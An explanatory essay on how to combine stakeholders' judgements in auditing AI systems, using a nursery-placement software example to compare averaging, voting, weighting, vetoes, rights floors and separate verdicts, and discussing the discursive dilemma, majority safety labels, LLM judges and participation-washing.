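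| Majority | Count the parties whose score is a pass | Pass (three to one) |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by the party's weight, then add | Depends on the weights |
| Veto | One failing score is enough | Fail |
| Floor of rights | Any violation of a listed right is a failure, whatever the scores | Depends on the complaint |
| Separate verdicts | Report each party's result | Three passes and one fail |
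| Referral | A court, regulator or elected body decides | Depends on the authority |

The average reflects how strongly each party feels. But it lets the city's savings make up for a family's missing childcare, even though the family doesn't receive them. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that an average means little if the scale is arbitrary. Suppose the auditor had used a scale with more room for bad results, and the parties had answered 6, 6, 5.5 and 1. Each party's score would still be on the same side of the pass mark, but the mean would be about 4.6, a fail.

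Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the pass mark were 6, the night-shift parents could make the software fail by reporting 1 instead of 3, which would lower the mean to 5.75. Dietrich and List think the median (the middle score) performs better overall, partly because a party cannot pull it further their way by exaggerating. Here the median lies between 6 and 8, so the software passes.

A majority vote gives each party an equal say and needs no common scale. It can also be more accurate than a single voter. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet showed that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, then the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. However, this argument applies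 only to questions with a correct answer, which may include whether the software fills places within a month, but not whether night-shift parents deserve priority.

The main objection to majority voting is that the same minority can lose every time, however badly the result hurts it. The verdict also depends on how the auditor divides people into parties. If the auditor split the night-shift parents into four groups by occupation, and each group gave the software a 3, the vote would be four to three against the software and the average score would drop to 4.86.

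A weighted sum can give more influence to the people with the most at stake. Let *w* be the night-shift parents' weight, and let the other three parties share the rest equally:

- weighted score = 3*w* + 7.33 × (1 − *w*)

The score falls below 5 once *w* exceeds about 0.54, so an auditor who wants the software to fail can choose 0.55. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weights and weights based on population express different moral priorities, so no choice of weights is neutral. An auditor could publish this threshold instead of choosing a weight. Readers could then ask whether night-shift parents should count for more than the other three parties together.

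A veto prevents the other parties from sacrificing anyone for their own benefit. ORCAA looked for dealbreaker concerns with a similar aim, although it gave nobody a veto. But if each of ten parties has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a system, 65% of systems will fail, and people will be left with whatever they had before. A party that finds the software acceptable could also threaten a veto to win a concession. A milder version uses the second-lowest score, which is 6 here, so it takes two objections to fail a system.

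A floor of rights can protect someone the auditor never asked, because it depends on what the system does to people. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set such a floor for companies. Privacy International's *A. United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* reports that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. According to the commentary reproduced in Global NAPs' *guiding principle 11*, a company's other efforts to support human rights do not "offset a failure to respect human rights". If the nursery software revealed a parent's illness to strangers, no amount of saved staff time would make up for it. A poor match with someone's working hours, however, would probably not violate a right.

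Somebody still has to write the list of rights and decide when a system has violated one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about safety limits on AI models and recommends that researchers report what the limits exclude, who set them, and whether they suppress some populations more than others.

Separate verdicts preserve information that a single score hides. A city that learns why night-shift parents judged the software a failure could reserve places with longer hours for them. But the city can't decide whether to use the software from three passes and a fail alone, and there can be many more than four verdicts. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants created 47 fairness criteria, only 15 of which used existing outcome measures unchanged.

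A legitimate authority can end the dispute, and people may be able to appeal its decision or vote it out of office. If the authority has a stake in the result, the losing side may not accept the decision. The city is one of the four parties here, so a court or an independent regulator would be a more credible judge than the city.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Even a panel that agrees on how to reason can reach two verdicts. Suppose three auditors all hold that a system is acceptable only if its goal is legitimate and it meets that goal:

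| | Is the goal legitimate? | Does the system meet it? | Is the system acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system fails by two votes to one if the chair asks the auditors whether it is acceptable, but passes if the chair asks them about the two premises and draws the conclusion from their answers. The auditors hold the same views in both cases, and none of them has reasoned badly.

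Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Their votes follow the same pattern as the auditors'. List and Pettit call the problem a discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. To support the purchase, an employee must accept that the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase even though each premise has majority support.

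When a system has to meet several conditions, voting on the premises is more lenient than voting on the conclusion. Any majority that accepts the system must also accept each premise, but each premise can win a majority even when most auditors reject at least one of them. If each of three auditors has an independent 60% chance of accepting each of two premises, the panel will pass 42% of systems by voting on the premises and 30% by voting on the conclusion.

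List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the problem. No rule can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgements, including everything that follows from them, if it also meets three conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements;
- it treats all members equally;
- it treats all propositions equally, and decides each one only from the members' judgements of that proposition.

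Groups can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. Voting only on the premises breaks the third condition, but it gives the panel reasons that support its verdict, which is useful in a published audit. However, members may disagree about which questions are the premises, and they can vote tactically. Auditor 2, who thinks the goal is legitimate but wants the system to fail the audit, could bring that about by voting that the goal is not legitimate.

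The panel could also let one member decide, which would give the members unequal power, or require a larger majority. With three connected questions, requiring more than two thirds of the members to support each judgement ensures consistency. A panel of three would then have to be unanimous, so these auditors would reach no judgement on any of the questions. Discussion might bring their views closer together, but this is not guaranteed.

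Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers does not prevent contradictions. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. An audit panel could contradict itself in the same way if it estimated how many people a system flags, what share of the flags are wrong, and how many people are wrongly flagged.

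An audit panel can avoid much of the difficulty by voting only on whether the system meets its goal. Auditors can investigate that, but they have no special authority to decide whether the goal is legitimate. An elected council or a court is usually better placed to do so. The panel should still report Auditor 3's objection, since the council may not have considered it.

### What majority labels hide

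AI developers combine judgements on a much larger scale when they pay people to label a model's answers as safe or unsafe. They typically collect a few ratings of each answer and keep the majority's label. Suppose 100 people rate an answer, 80 from one group and 20 from another. If 16 in the first group and 18 in the second consider it unsafe, the majority label is "safe", although 90% of the smaller group disagrees.

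In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tried to make this choice visible. Their program predicts how each individual rater would label an online comment, and lets the user choose the members of a simulated jury. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, the more diverse membership changed 14% of the program's classifications. Choosing jurors is a form of weighting, so the objection to weights still applies, because the moderators decided whose views counted. The jurors' votes were also predictions, and real people might have voted differently.

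Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected an unusually large number of ratings per conversation. After they removed unreliable raters, 104 people in the United States had rated each of 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot. The majority of raters disagreed with the safety experts on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these only the experts considered the conversation unsafe. The comparison treats the raters as one group, so it does not show how much demographic groups disagreed with each other.

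In a later, more direct test, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate AI-generated images together with their prompts. The researchers simulated small evaluations by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed. A developer who used only the overall result would probably have missed these complaints.

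The researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about, so such cases may be rarer in ordinary use. The groups' scores also overlapped considerably. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score for personal harm than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. An auditor therefore should not assume that one Black rater can speak for the others.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with ordinary paid raters on 2,885 pairs of AI answers where the members of each group agreed among themselves. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the pairs, yet both produced the same ranking of six models because many of the differences cancelled out. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change places in a ranking of ten. Hidden disagreement may therefore leave a ranking of a few very different models unchanged, but someone who needs a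 verdict on a particular answer cannot rely on the differences cancelling out.

Using a language model as the judge, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests for political bias, can make the choice of raters even harder to see. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the ordinary raters than with the experts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for checking such judges against people. In its simulations, a judge that followed the larger group of raters usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. The paper recommends other versions of the test for researchers who want a judge to represent each perspective. It also warns against using the test when people agree very little, because even a judge that answers at random may then pass.

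Stakeholders sometimes disagree for reasons other than different values. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the paper treats disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult. *PluriHarms* (2026) instead treats it as reflecting people's diverse values. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports a position in between, because majority voting reduced some of the variation between individual raters but may also have overridden defensible minority readings.

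An auditor could partly separate noise from real disagreement by asking the same people to rate the same items again. If they change their answers, as many security evaluators did after nine months, the disagreement is at least partly noise, and combining ratings will help. If two groups keep giving opposite answers, more ratings will only measure the split more precisely. This test requires keeping each person's ratings, and Jha found that two of the four datasets he considered could not support his comparison.

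### Is failure then only a matter of opinion?

If the nursery software fails for one party and succeeds for three, a critic may object that "failure" now means only that somebody dislikes it. Research on public policy partly supports this objection. Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, argue that success and failure are labels people apply to a policy, and that there is no self-evident standard for how far a policy may depart from its plans before it fails.

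But Bovens and 't Hart also distinguish a policy's measured performance from its reputation. Early in the AIDS epidemic, a limited number of people in France caught HIV through infected blood, and the scandal forced ministers to resign. Spain's medical authorities were far less effective, and many more avoidable infections occurred there, but there was little political reaction. If failure were only a matter of opinion, Spain's policy would have been the better one. People who disagree about whether a policy failed can still agree on how many patients became infected.

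Separate verdicts can be just as factual. "The software offers suitable hours to only one in ten night-shift parents" is true or false for everyone, including the city. The parents' criterion determines only which fact the auditor measures, not the result. The city may accept the finding and still argue that other things matter more.

Stakeholders' criteria also overlap more than the objection suggests. In *Whose Success Counts?*, Andrews (2026) asked 121 policy practitioners how often they considered each of 30 criteria, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Civic advocates averaged 4.00 for whether people saw the process and its results as fair, while policy designers averaged 3.35. But all four groups averaged at least 4.15 for whether a programme achieved its goals, and at least 4.05 for whether people saw the work as legal and free of corruption. The respondents were Andrews's former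 students, so they may agree more than the public would. Even so, the survey suggests that people in different roles often share criteria but give them different emphasis.

The objection is stronger against an auditor who gives every criterion equal standing. A parent who wants nursery places reserved for his own religion could also say that the software had failed him. Under a definition from the political scientist Allan McConnell, quoted in *Policy failure*, a policy fails only if it does not achieve its proponents' basic goals and has strong opposition or almost no support. One disappointed parent could not make a policy fail by this test, but neither could any number of people harmed by a policy that achieved those goals. A floor of rights works better because it can exclude the parent's discriminatory demand without treating the proponents' goals as the standard.

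### Participation without power

Another objection is that asking stakeholders for their judgements can make a decision look legitimate when they had no chance of changing it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls this "participation-washing". The problem is older than AI. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies involved office workers in designing new technology in the 1970s and 1980s, which improved the products but was very unlikely to give the workers more power.

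*The urban right to AI* (2026) applies Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation from urban planning. On the lowest rungs, organisers manage people's dissent. On the middle rungs they invite people's opinions, and on the highest they give people a share of control. User surveys and one-off consultations about AI belong in the middle, because the organisers can ignore the answers. Amsterdam's Participation Council was in this position when it asked the city to stop its welfare model and the city revised it instead.

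The choice of aggregation rule can have the same effect without anyone openly ignoring the answers. In the nursery example, even if the night-shift parents had given the software 0, it would still have passed with a mean of 5.5. The city could truthfully report that it had consulted them and counted their score equally, even though no score they gave could have changed the verdict.

This is a good reason not to treat consultation as consent, but people without power can still supply useful information. The night-shift parents know which hours they need, and the city may improve the software once it finds out. Giving these parents control would also raise the question of who chose them to speak for other parents. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for giving communities real influence, but accepts that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare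 and criminal justice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) likewise argues that meaningful control of AI requires a democratic process, but accepts that such a process does not guarantee good results.

One remedy is to record what participants asked for and what changed as a result, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes. Because organisations might fill in the record without sharing any power, the paper also calls for independent oversight. *The urban right to AI* favours enforceable powers, including rights to an audit and conditions that automatically pause a system. For example, the city could announce, before asking anyone for a score, that it would suspend the software if any group of parents scored it below 4.
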